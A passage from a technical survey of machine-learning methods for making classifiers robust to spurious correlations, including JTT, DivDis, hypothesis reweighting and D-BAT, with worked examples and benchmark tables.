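On MultiNLI, filtering raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER, where the classifier predicts whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, filtering left worst-group accuracy about the same (50.2%, compared with 50.5% without it) but raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4%. In hand-checked samples of 100 examples, Chen and colleagues found 24 annotation errors among the FEVER outliers and one among the other examples; on MultiNLI the counts were ten and four. One FEVER outlier was labelled "supports" even though the claim dated the song "Nice & Slow" to 1968 and the evidence dated it to 1998. The filter therefore removes some mislabelled examples, but most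 of the examples it removes are labelled correctly.

END, the method of Oh and colleagues, selects examples by the first network's uncertainty instead of its errors. It measures uncertainty by the entropy −Σ p log p of the predicted class probabilities, which depends on the photograph but not on its label. For a simplified linear model, Oh and colleagues proved that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but are more common among examples with high loss.

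The selection only works if the first network is unsure about the counterexamples. If the network confidently calls a cow on sand a camel, its prediction has low entropy and END misses the photograph. Oh and colleagues therefore penalise overconfidence and average the predictions of several snapshots of the network. They also replace the usual loss −log p, where p is the probability of the given label, with 2 − 2p. At p = 0.01, the usual loss has a slope of 100 and the replacement has a slope of 2, so a few wrong labels influence training much less. In a test with 30% of the labels flipped, up to 30% of the examples that END selected were counterexamples, compared with 5% of the training data.

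*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* instead restricts the weights. A second model assigns them, and it must be a simple function of the classifier's learned features. Such a function can pick out "waterbirds on land", but not random labelling errors, which have nothing in common. Without added label errors, the method came within half a point of JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. When label errors were added, it did significantly better than JTT on the two image datasets tested.

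*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a reweighting method that lost little worst-group accuracy even with 40% of the class labels corrupted. But the method needs a separate set of examples with reliable class and group labels.

### Memorising the repeated examples

Even with a perfect error set, the second network can memorise the 50 repeated photographs and use the background for everything else. The weights then lose their effect, as with group DRO, because losses close to zero stay close to zero when multiplied by λ. Without a penalty on large parameters or early stopping, logistic regression on linearly separable classes provably converges to exactly the same boundary whatever positive weights the examples have.

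LaBonte and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in networks. They drew examples from each class equally often and trained until the network fit the data almost perfectly, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. Giving the rarer class more weight in the loss, instead of drawing its examples more often, had the same effect.

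They believe that the networks overfit the smallest group in the rarer class. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond people as blond people, so balanced sampling shows the network each of the 1,387 blond men 5.7 times as often as a typical non-blond person. JTT can repeat examples far more often. With the setting that Liu and colleagues chose for CelebA, it repeats every blond man in the error set 50 times per epoch.

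Discarding examples of the larger class avoids the repetition, but it can remove counterexamples too. Cutting the landbirds in Waterbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards part of the larger class and balances the rest by repetition. With a two-to-one class ratio after discarding, this gave 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for repetition alone. On CelebA it made the collapse less severe, but discarding alone still did better.

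Stopping the second network's training early also appears to help. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with no early stopping and a weak penalty on large parameters, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 points over the four datasets. The drop was 12 points for the method that samples all groups equally often, but only 1.5 points for the method that cuts all groups to the size of the smallest.

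### Simple balancing

Class balancing did at least as well as JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA, and it also performs well across more datasets. The table shows Idrissi and colleagues' averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments for class balancing and other balancing methods.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 39 |
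| JTT | No | 74.1% | 74 |
| Sample classes equally often | No | 76.2% | 39 |
| Cut classes to equal size | No | 69.6% | 19 |
| Sample groups equally often | Yes | 78.4% | 33 |
| Cut groups to equal size | Yes | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 39 |

On Waterbirds, cutting the groups to equal size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training photographs, 56 from each group. Training on these still gave 89.1%, the highest score of any method in that comparison. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the task may be easy for networks pretrained on a large image collection, or that the methods that keep all the data may use it poorly.

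Class balancing helps only where the counterexamples are concentrated in a rare class, as the blond men are in CelebA. In the cow example, the classes are already equal, so balancing them would change nothing. Chen and colleagues note that the same is true of MultiNLI. A designer with equal classes and no group labels still needs JTT or a similar method.

### Group labels for tuning

JTT depends heavily on the group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points on average.

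To find out how many labelled examples JTT needs for this purpose, Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with smaller validation sets.

| Worst-group accuracy of JTT | Full validation set | One fifth | One tenth | One twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

One twentieth of the CelebA validation set is 993 faces, but for Waterbirds it is about 60 photographs, or 15 per group on average. In a group of 15, a single photograph can change the measured accuracy by almost seven points. About a hundred labelled examples were enough here, but someone has to know which spurious feature to label and then do the labelling.

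When group labels are available, it may be better to train on some of them. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then retrain only its last layer with group DRO on half of the validation set. They use the other half to choose settings. This gave 90.9% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, well above JTT. With only 5% of the validation labels, it reached 87.8% and 87.3%.

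The second stage needs examples that the network has not seen. In a related test on Waterbirds, Nguyen and colleagues obtained 89.6% when they retrained the last layer on 30% of the training data that they had set aside, and 75.2% when they retrained it on the same data as the rest of the network. The network has already fitted those examples, so their losses contain little information about which features work on new ones.

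According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retraining on data with equally sized groups probably sets an upper limit on what any last-layer method can achieve without group labels.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried to tune without group labels. They chose between balancing methods by accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires only ordinary labels. On all three datasets, this picked the same method as worst-group accuracy did. That is encouraging, but choosing between a few balancing schemes is easier than finding JTT's stopping time and λ. In the cow example, the background rule is right on about 95% of each class, so its worst-class score would be only about five points below the animal rule's.

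Several methods from 2025 infer the missing information from the network itself. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* predicts group labels with a biased model and then corrects for the imbalance between the predicted groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses the network's uncertainty to find where it relies too much on a spurious feature. Like JTT before them, neither needs group labels in training, and selecting by uncertainty may also reduce the damage from wrong labels. But if the spurious feature correlates perfectly with the label in all the labelled data, neither can infer the intended feature. Tuning with group labels is still common enough that a comparison in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) has a separate symbol for methods that use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

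## Making heads statistically independent: DivDis

When the background matches the label in every labelled photograph, JTT has no counterexamples to repeat. Lee and colleagues proposed Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis) for this case in 2022 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. DivDis also uses unlabelled target data in which the features conflict, such as the 400 desert photographs.

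DivDis trains one network with several *heads*. Each head is a final layer that turns the output of the shared network into a prediction, so two heads can share nearly all their parameters and still classify the same photograph differently. In the first stage, the heads are trained to fit the source labels, while a disagreement loss penalizes matching predictions on the target data. The designer then picks one head, usually using a few target labels.

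### The training objective

For heads f_1, ..., f_N, the first stage minimises

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i).

The term L_xent is the usual cross-entropy loss of a head on the source labels. L_MI is the *mutual information* between the predictions ŷ_i and ŷ_j of two heads on the target data:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p(ŷ_i = a, ŷ_j = b) log [ p(ŷ_i = a, ŷ_j = b) / ( p(ŷ_i = a) p(ŷ_j = b) ) ].

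Mutual information measures how much we learn about one head's answer from seeing the other's. It is zero when the two answers are statistically independent, because the probability of each pair of answers is then the product of their separate probabilities.

A head that answers "cow" for every target photograph is independent of any other head, so it would also bring the mutual information to zero. Such a head could still fit the source labels if it could tell the desert camera's images from the source photographs, for instance by their image quality. L_reg makes this solution expensive:

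L_reg(f_i) = Σ_a p(ŷ_i = a) log [ p(ŷ_i = a) / p(y = a) ].

Here p(y) is the share of each class that the designer expects in the target data. A designer with no better information can use the class shares in the source data as a guess. On Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% with this term and 77.5% without it, and on MultiNLI-CC it was 71.5% with the term and 67.6% without. The term made less than a point of difference on two of the four CelebA-CC tasks. The guess can be rough, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still close to 80% when Lee and colleagues set the expected share to only 0.1.

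Each training step uses a batch of source photographs for L_xent and a batch of target photographs for the other two terms, which roughly doubles the time and memory of an ordinary step. To estimate the joint distribution, DivDis multiplies the probabilities that the two heads give for the same photograph. Suppose the first head gives a cow on sand a 0.9 probability of being a cow and the second gives it 0.2. The photograph then contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to "both say cow", 0.72 to "cow, camel", 0.02 to "camel, cow" and 0.08 to "both say camel". Averaging over the B photographs in the batch gives

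p(ŷ_i = a, ŷ_j = b) ≈ (1/B) Σ_x f_i(x)_a f_j(x)_b,

where f_i(x)_a is the probability that head i gives to class a. The average of f_i(x)_a alone estimates p(ŷ_i = a). All of these operations have gradients, so the network can learn from the loss in the ordinary way. The estimate is slightly too high in small batches, because independent answers rarely look perfectly independent in a small sample. For two confident heads and two classes, the average excess is about 1/(2B), or 0.03 for a batch of 16.

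The designer must also choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Lee and colleagues used λ₁ = 10 in most experiments but 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC. When they varied both weights on Waterbirds and CelebA, settings with higher accuracy on held-out source data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on target data. They conclude that labelled source data are enough for tuning. However, the correlations in both datasets are partial, so the held-out source data contain counterexamples. When the correlation is complete, source accuracy can show that λ₁ is too high for the heads to fit the labels, but it cannot show whether one of them has learned the intended feature.

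### Why the heads should be independent, not opposite

Mutual information penalises a head that reverses every prediction of the other head as much as one that copies them, because in both cases one head's predictions determine the other's. A more obvious loss would reward the two heads for disagreeing as often as possible. Lee and colleagues object that a head could satisfy that loss by reversing the other's predictions on the target data while still using the same feature.

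The table shows the loss for several pairs of heads at a mix rate of 0.5, where each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the target photographs. Every head assigns probability 1 to its answer, and p(y) is 0.5 for each class. Columns with two answers list the first head's answer first.

| First head and second head | Cow, cow | Cow, camel | Camel, cow | Camel, camel | L_MI | Sum of L_reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
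| Animal and animal | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Animal and reversed animal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Animal and always "cow" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Animal and "cow" if there is a cow or grass | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Animal and background | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For two identical heads, the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For an animal head and a background head, every term contains ln(0.25/0.25) = 0, so the mutual information is zero. This is the only pair in the table with no penalty.

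The example also shows how the loss makes the heads disagree on the right photographs. The source labels teach both heads to answer "cow" for a cow on grass and "camel" for a camel on sand, so the heads agree on these photographs, which make up half of the target set. Two independent heads that each answer "cow" half the time agree on exactly half of all photographs, so they must disagree on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Being unsure about these conflicting photographs is not enough, because if both heads gave each class a probability of 0.5 on them, the mutual information would be 0.131 rather than zero.

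At the desert camera's mix rate of 0.4, the mutual information between an animal head and a background head is 0.020, still close to the minimum. Experiments by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, later confirmed that DivDis works best when the features conflict on half of the unlabelled inputs.

### How the heads separate during training

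Lee and colleagues used points on a plane to watch the heads separate. The source data contained one class in the upper left quadrant and the other in the lower right, so either a vertical or a horizontal line could separate the classes. The target data covered all four quadrants. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the two heads learned almost the same boundary, and their cross-entropy fell while their mutual information rose. The mutual information then fell as well, and one head learned the vertical boundary while the other learned the horizontal one.

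In a variant, noise prevented the vertical boundary from fitting all the source labels, but one head still found it. This is encouraging because ordinary training would favour the boundary unaffected by the noise. With 20 heads instead of two, the boundaries spread over the whole range of lines that fit the source data.

Complex image features are harder to recover. In one task, each input was a two-by-two collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of which fully predicted the label in the source data. Lee and colleagues tested every head on collages in which the four features were uncorrelated, and recorded the best head's accuracy for each feature, where chance is 50%.

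| Feature | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

The two extra heads helped most with the house numbers, but no head learned much about the photographs. Benoit and colleagues tested other datasets and found no meaningful improvement from training more than two classifiers. Adding heads is therefore not a reliable way to get a network to learn a difficult feature.

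### Choosing a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose a head after the first stage.

In *active querying*, the designer ranks the target inputs by the heads' total disagreement, Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|. A person labels the top m inputs, and the designer keeps the head that gets the most right. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right wherever they disagree, so each label there favors one head over the other. However, the top-ranked inputs may not be typical of the rest. If the heads disagreed most about blurred photographs, for example, the labels would mostly show which head is more accurate on them.

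*Random querying* uses labels for randomly chosen target inputs. A person can label these before training begins, but many of the labels will be useless. Animal and background agree on 600 of the 1,000 desert photographs, so there is a 13% chance that they agree on all four of the photographs in a random sample of four.

The last option, which requires no target labels, is to look at which part of a *source* image each head uses. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. On a composite image of a digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, both heads gave the same answer, but one heat map highlighted the digit and the other the photograph. A person who knows that the photograph is the intended feature can choose a head from this single image. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison when a dataset marks the outline or position of each object.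 Heat maps are less useful when the features overlap, because a map that highlights a cow's body does not show whether the head uses its shape or its colour.

### How many labels the choice requires

On the composite images, active querying needed only one label to find the better head, while random querying needed up to about 32. Lee and colleagues used active querying with 16 labels by default for real datasets.

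They also compared DivDis with two methods that train on the target labels. Both methods started from the completely correlated source data of Waterbirds-CC or CelebA-CC and received between 4 and 128 labelled target examples. One added these examples to the training set and trained as usual. The other, deep feature reweighting, retrained only the last layer on a group-balanced set of target examples. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128.

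The comparison counts only labels, but DivDis also trained on the unlabelled target data, which neither of the other methods used. It then needed labels only to choose between two trained heads, whereas the other methods needed them to learn a new rule.

Lee and colleagues give a bound on the number of random labels that are enough to find the best head with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ².

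N is the number of heads, and Δ is the difference in target error rate between the best head and the second best. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random examples is likely to be from its true value. For each head, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). If no head is off by more than Δ/2, the best head also has the lowest measured error rate. Summing these bounds over all N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

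In the desert, the animal head makes no errors and the background head gets 40% of the photographs wrong, so the gap Δ is 0.4. For two heads and δ = 0.05, the bound is 55 labels. With 20 heads and the same gap it would be 84, but with two heads and a gap of 0.1 it would be 877. The bound therefore depends far more on the gap between the best two heads than on the number of heads.

The bound is very conservative in this example, because six random photographs have a 95% chance of including at least one conflict, and a single conflict is enough to identify the animal head. The bound also requires randomly drawn labels, so it does not apply to active querying.

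### Comparison with ensembles

Disagreement during training is essential to these results. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis on Waterbirds-CC with three other ways of using two classifiers. One was a 2021 method from Damien Teney and others that pushes networks to depend on different features of the input.

| Method on Waterbirds-CC | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
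| Teney's method (2021) | 33.4% |
| Two independent networks, choosing the better one with target labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the independent networks helped little because both relied on the background. Benoit and colleagues point out that choosing well cannot compensate if none of the classifiers has learned the intended feature. In their experiments, they assumed a perfect choice and studied the first stage.

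The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays in which drains had misled the ordinary classifier. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. Pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled data, reached 0.721. For patients with a drain, the AUC barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. Lee and colleagues had chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. A hospital could do this only if it already suspected the drains were a problem and knew which images contained them.

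### Tumour detection in a new hospital

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with test slides from a new hospital, is a less artificial test because nobody removed groups from it to create a complete correlation. The source data contain 455,954 labelled patches of tissue, and DivDis also used 600,030 unlabelled patches from outside the source hospitals.

DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the test hospital. Lee and colleagues compared this with the scores of five other methods that use unlabelled data. They took those scores from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), which also contains the scores for ordinary training and SwAV below.

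| Method | Use of unlabelled data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | Trains on the network's own predictions | 67.7% |
| DANN | Makes source and target features hard to tell apart | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training without data augmentation | None | 70.8% |
| FixMatch | Trains on its own predictions for altered images | 71.0% |
| CORAL | Matches the means and covariances of the features | 77.9% |
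| Ordinary training with data augmentation | None | 82.0% |
| Noisy Student | Trains a new network on an earlier network's predictions | 86.7% |
| DivDis | Makes the heads' predictions independent | 90.4% |
| SwAV | Pretrains the network on the unlabelled images | 91.4% |

DivDis had the best score in the table Lee and colleagues published, but that table did not include SwAV. The difference between 90.4% and 91.4% is well within the variation between runs, so the two methods perform about equally here.

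The experimental conditions also differed. The methods in the earlier paper used unlabelled images from the test hospital, while Lee and colleagues used the unlabelled validation images. However, if DivDis followed its default procedure, it had 16 target labels for choosing a head. Data augmentation, which randomly changes the colours and other properties of the training images, raised the accuracy of ordinary training by more than 11 points. This gain is larger than the gap between ordinary training with augmentation and DivDis, so a fair comparison would need to use the same augmentation for both. The 90.4% accuracy shows that DivDis works on a large dataset, but it is weak evidence that independent heads caused the high accuracy.

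### Reweighting the heads

DivDis keeps only one head. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps all the heads and uses a few target labels to weight them. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn worked on both methods. The reweighting paper first appeared as *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* and came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

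Hypothesis reweighting, or HyRe, starts with equal weights for K heads. After a person has labelled some target examples, head k receives the weight

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

where L_k is the number of those examples that the head gets wrong. The final prediction is the weighted average Σ_k w_k f_k(x). If an animal head and a background head start with equal weights, three labelled conflicts raise the weight of the animal head to 95%. The network's parameters stay the same, so a system could adapt to each user almost instantly.

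The formula is a form of Bayesian updating in which errors replace probabilities. Counting errors limits the influence of each label. When Lee, Williams and colleagues used cross-entropy for L_k instead, a single mislabelled example could nearly eliminate a good head. In one test with ten labelled examples, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts and to 62.3% with cross-entropy.

HyRe has no disagreement loss. Each head adds its trainable output to the output of a small, fixed random network, so every head has to learn a different correction to fit the same labels. Lee, Williams and colleagues had tried disagreement losses, including the one from DivDis, but found that these losses could outweigh the training labels and produce heads that were diverse but inaccurate. They report this only as an impression from early experiments.

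Lee, Williams and colleagues mainly apply their method to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots. Different people can want different things from an answer, so preference data from many people may support several rules, as the cow photographs do. The researchers added 100 heads to existing reward models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the heads added only 0.03% more parameters. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 27 preference datasets.

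| Version | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads with equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 labelled pair per dataset | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labelled pairs per dataset | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labelled pairs per dataset | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights, found with the test labels | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The improvements over the original models are small, and one label per dataset made the smaller model worse. Using five labels for each of the 27 datasets also requires 135 labels in total, and the original models had none of them. The last row is more promising, since it shows that some combinations of heads are better than those found using ten labels.

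Keeping several heads has a clearer advantage when preferences conflict. One experiment used separate datasets of preferences for helpful and for harmless answers. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 66.3% to 64.2%. Fine-tuning the reward model on the harmlessness data gave much higher accuracy on harmlessness, 73.3%, but only 32.1% on helpfulness, well below chance.

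Dividing L_k by a small enough number puts almost all the weight on the head with the fewest errors, which is close to DivDis's choice of a single head. On ten of the RewardBench datasets, this gave 92.9% accuracy with 20 labels per dataset, compared with 93.7% for the standard weights. With one label, the two versions were practically equal. Averaging over several good heads therefore helped a little, though this experiment used 100 fairly similar heads rather than two opposing ones. Active querying mattered less than it had for DivDis. With 40 labels, the best active strategy reached 89.8% on RewardBench, and labeling randomly chosen examples reached 88.8%.

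On Camelyon17, reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%. It did better than fine-tuning with four or eight labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew. On four other datasets whose target data differed from the source data, including CivilComments, reweighting was essentially no better than equal weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that none of the heads, alone or in combination, had learned what was needed for the target data. The random networks had made the heads different, but no disagreement loss on target data had trained them to differ on the inputs where the features conflict.

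## Making models give opposite answers: D-BAT

Diversity-By-disAgreement Training (D-BAT) trains complete networks one after another, and penalises each new network for giving the same answer as an earlier one on any unlabelled input. DivDis instead trains heads whose predictions are statistically independent. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed D-BAT at about the same time as DivDis appeared, and derives it from a bound on the error that a trained model can make on target data. The paper was presented at ICLR 2023, which listed it among the top 5% of papers.

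### The discrepancy bound

Let h₁ be a model trained in the ordinary way, and let F* be the set of functions with the lowest possible loss on the source data. Write d(h, h′) for the share of target inputs on which two functions give different answers. The target error of h₁ is d(h₁, h_T), where h_T is the correct labelling of the target data, which the designer does not have. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one function h* in F* also classifies all the target data correctly. On the target data, h* and h_T are then identical, so

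d(h₁, h_T) = d(h₁, h*) ≤ max_{h ∈ F*} d(h₁, h).

The inequality holds because h* belongs to F* and the maximum is taken over all of F*. The right-hand side contains no target labels, so a designer can approximate it by training a second model to fit the source labels and to disagree with h₁ on as many target inputs as possible.

Suppose animal and background are completely correlated in the cow and camel photographs, and h₁ has learned the background rule. Of the four rules that fit the labels, the animal rule disagrees with h₁ on 400 of the 1,000 desert photographs, and each of the two mixed rules disagrees on 200. The largest disagreement is 0.4, so h₁ gets at most 40% of the desert photographs wrong. The bound is exact here because the intended rule, the animal rule, disagrees most with h₁.

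A real network can represent far more than four rules. If it can distinguish the desert camera's pictures from the source photographs, it can fit every source label and still contradict h₁ on every desert photograph. The bound is then 100%, which is trivially true. The bound is informative only when something, such as the network's architecture or its preference for simple functions, prevents the network from learning such rules.

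The bound assumes that one function fits both the source and the target labels. If this is false, the correct target labelling lies outside F*, and h₁ can make more errors than the bound allows. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) gives a version of the bound for this case, with an extra term λ, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single function can achieve. Suppose the staff at the desert station apply the labels a little differently, so that the best function makes no source errors but gets 50 desert photographs wrong. Then λ is 0.05 and the bound rises from 40% to 45%. Calculating λ requires target labels, so a designer without them can't know whether to add 0.05 or 0.5. In practice, Mishra and Liu set λ to zero, on the grounds that the correct labelling is usually the same for the source and the target.

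Even if the premise is true, the bound limits only the error of h₁, not the second model's. Pagliardini and colleagues justify using the second model for predictions by arguing that a set of widely spaced models is more likely to include one close to h*. In the example, the background rule alone can be 0.4 away from the intended rule. If we add the animal rule, none of the four rules is more than 0.2 from the nearer model. But adding either mixed rule would also reduce the largest distance to 0.2, so the argument supports using varied models more than maximizing their disagreement.

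There is also evidence that the correct labelling is rarely as far from h₁ as it could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used similar reasoning to estimate the target error of a finished classifier. They train a "critic", a linear function of the classifier's features or outputs, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree on target data. Their bound is

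target error ≤ source error + (target disagreement − source disagreement) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.09. The bound requires the critic's gap between target and source disagreement to be at least as large as that of the correct labelling.

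When the critic used all the features, the bound held in every test across 11 image datasets, excluding tests of classifiers trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. It differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average. Part of that gap is the allowance for small samples. Rosenfeld and Garg also point out that nobody chooses the correct labels to contradict a particular classifier. A second model trained for maximum disagreement is therefore likely to contradict h₁ on some inputs that h₁ classifies correctly.

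### The loss and the order of training

For two classes, let p be the probability that h₁ gives to "cow" for a target photograph, and q the probability that the second model h₂ gives to it. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, they would disagree with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The D-BAT loss is minus the logarithm of this:

A(h₁, h₂) = −log [ p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ].

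| h₁ | h₂ | Probability of disagreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cow | 90% camel | 0.82 | 0.198 |
| 90% cow | 50% each | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 90% cow | 90% cow | 0.18 | 1.715 |
| 99% cow | 99% cow | 0.0198 | 3.922 |

In the first row, the models disagree if each gives its favoured answer (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or each gives the other one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The slope of the loss with respect to q is (2p − 1) divided by the probability of disagreement. At 90% confidence, the slope is 4.4 where the models agree and 1.0 where they disagree, so the photographs where they agree have more influence. If h₁ is undecided (p = 0.5), the slope is zero and the photograph has no influence.

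Training has two steps. The designer trains h₁ on the source labels in the ordinary way and freezes it. The designer then trains h₂, usually from a random starting point, to minimise

source loss of h₂ + α · (average of A(h₁, h₂) on the unlabelled data),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. A third model would receive the average penalty against h₁ and h₂, and so on.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, as DivDis does with its heads, but found the process unstable. On points in a plane, it produced two models with more complicated boundaries than necessary, and neither was the simple solution that ordinary training finds. The researchers want to keep that solution because the simplest feature may be the intended one.

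Unlike mutual information, the D-BAT loss is a sum over individual inputs, so small batches do not distort it. Pagliardini and colleagues also call mutual information the wrong measure of diversity. They give the example of a target set in which the features conflict on every input. The animal and background rules then always give opposite answers, so their mutual information is as high as it can be and DivDis would reject the pair. The objection is fair for such data but does not apply to a balanced target set, where the two rules are independent.

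### More than two classes

With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one of the models predicts and merges all the others into a single class. If the classes are "cow", "camel" and "goat" and h₁ predicts "cow", h₂ can lower its loss by favouring either "camel" or "goat".

Rosenfeld and Garg criticise this loss because a model can make it very small while still agreeing with h₁. For example, in a task with 65 classes, h₂ could give h₁'s predicted class a probability of 2% and every other class about 1.5%. If h₁ is certain, the loss is only −log 0.98, or about 0.02, but both models still predict the same class. Rosenfeld and Garg propose a loss that instead compares the score of h₁'s predicted class with the average score of the others, and report that it finds more disagreement than the D-BAT loss.

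In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that for more than two classes, minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's replacement loss does not guarantee the greatest possible difference between target and source disagreement, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Under the same conditions, the loss −log(1 − p) does guarantee this, where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the other model's answer. The D-BAT loss takes this form when h₁ is certain and the classes are merged into two groups, h₁'s answer and all the others.

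The proof doesn't contradict the 65-class example, since a model that minimised the loss completely would reduce the 2% to zero. Marchant and colleagues tested 130 combinations of dataset and model, and in almost 80% of them −log(1 − p) produced at least as much disagreement as Rosenfeld and Garg's loss. The two sets of experiments support different losses, so it is unclear which is better in practice. With two classes, and when h₁ gives one of them a probability of 1, all three losses are equivalent up to a constant factor.

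### When disagreement leads to a different feature

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a simple setting. Each input consists of two binary features, C and S. In the source data, both features always equal the label, and the two labels are equally common. The first model has learned to use only C. The unlabelled data contain only the two inputs where C and S differ, in equal numbers.

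If C is the background and S the animal, the unlabelled photographs are cows on sand and camels on grass. The first model calls the cow on sand a camel and the camel on grass a cow. With h₁ certain of its answers, the average penalty is

½ [ −log P₂(cow | cow on sand) − log P₂(camel | camel on grass) ],

where P₂ is the probability that the second model gives. The penalty is lowest when both probabilities are 1. The source labels determine the answers for cows on grass and camels on sand, so the second model has learned the animal rule.

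The result depends on having only four possible inputs. With so few, reversing the background rule on the unlabelled photographs is the same as following the animal, so the proof can't address the objection that models with opposite predictions may still use the same feature. The unlabelled data also contain only photographs where the animal and background conflict, and Benoit and colleagues later found that D-BAT works best under this condition. Pagliardini and colleagues expect the method to work more generally if the unlabelled data contain the features in enough different combinations, but the theorem does not show this.

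### Experiments with shortcuts and new domains

In three of the six datasets used to test D-BAT, an unintended feature correlates completely with the label in the training images. In Coloured MNIST, every digit has its own colour. The other two datasets show a handwritten zero or one above a second image. In one, the second image is a car or truck, as in the tests of Shah and colleagues, and in the other it is a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST. The test images have a random colour or a random digit on top, so only the intended feature predicts the label.

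The remaining datasets are Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and Office-Home. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on product pictures and clip art, and tested them on ordinary photographs.

They ran most experiments twice, first with unlabelled data from the test distribution and then with unlabelled data from elsewhere. D-BAT trained two models in each case, and the table gives the overall test accuracy of the one with the higher validation accuracy.

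| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | Other unlabelled data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | Digits 5 to 9 in random colours | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | Other types of clothing | 52.9% | 89.0% |
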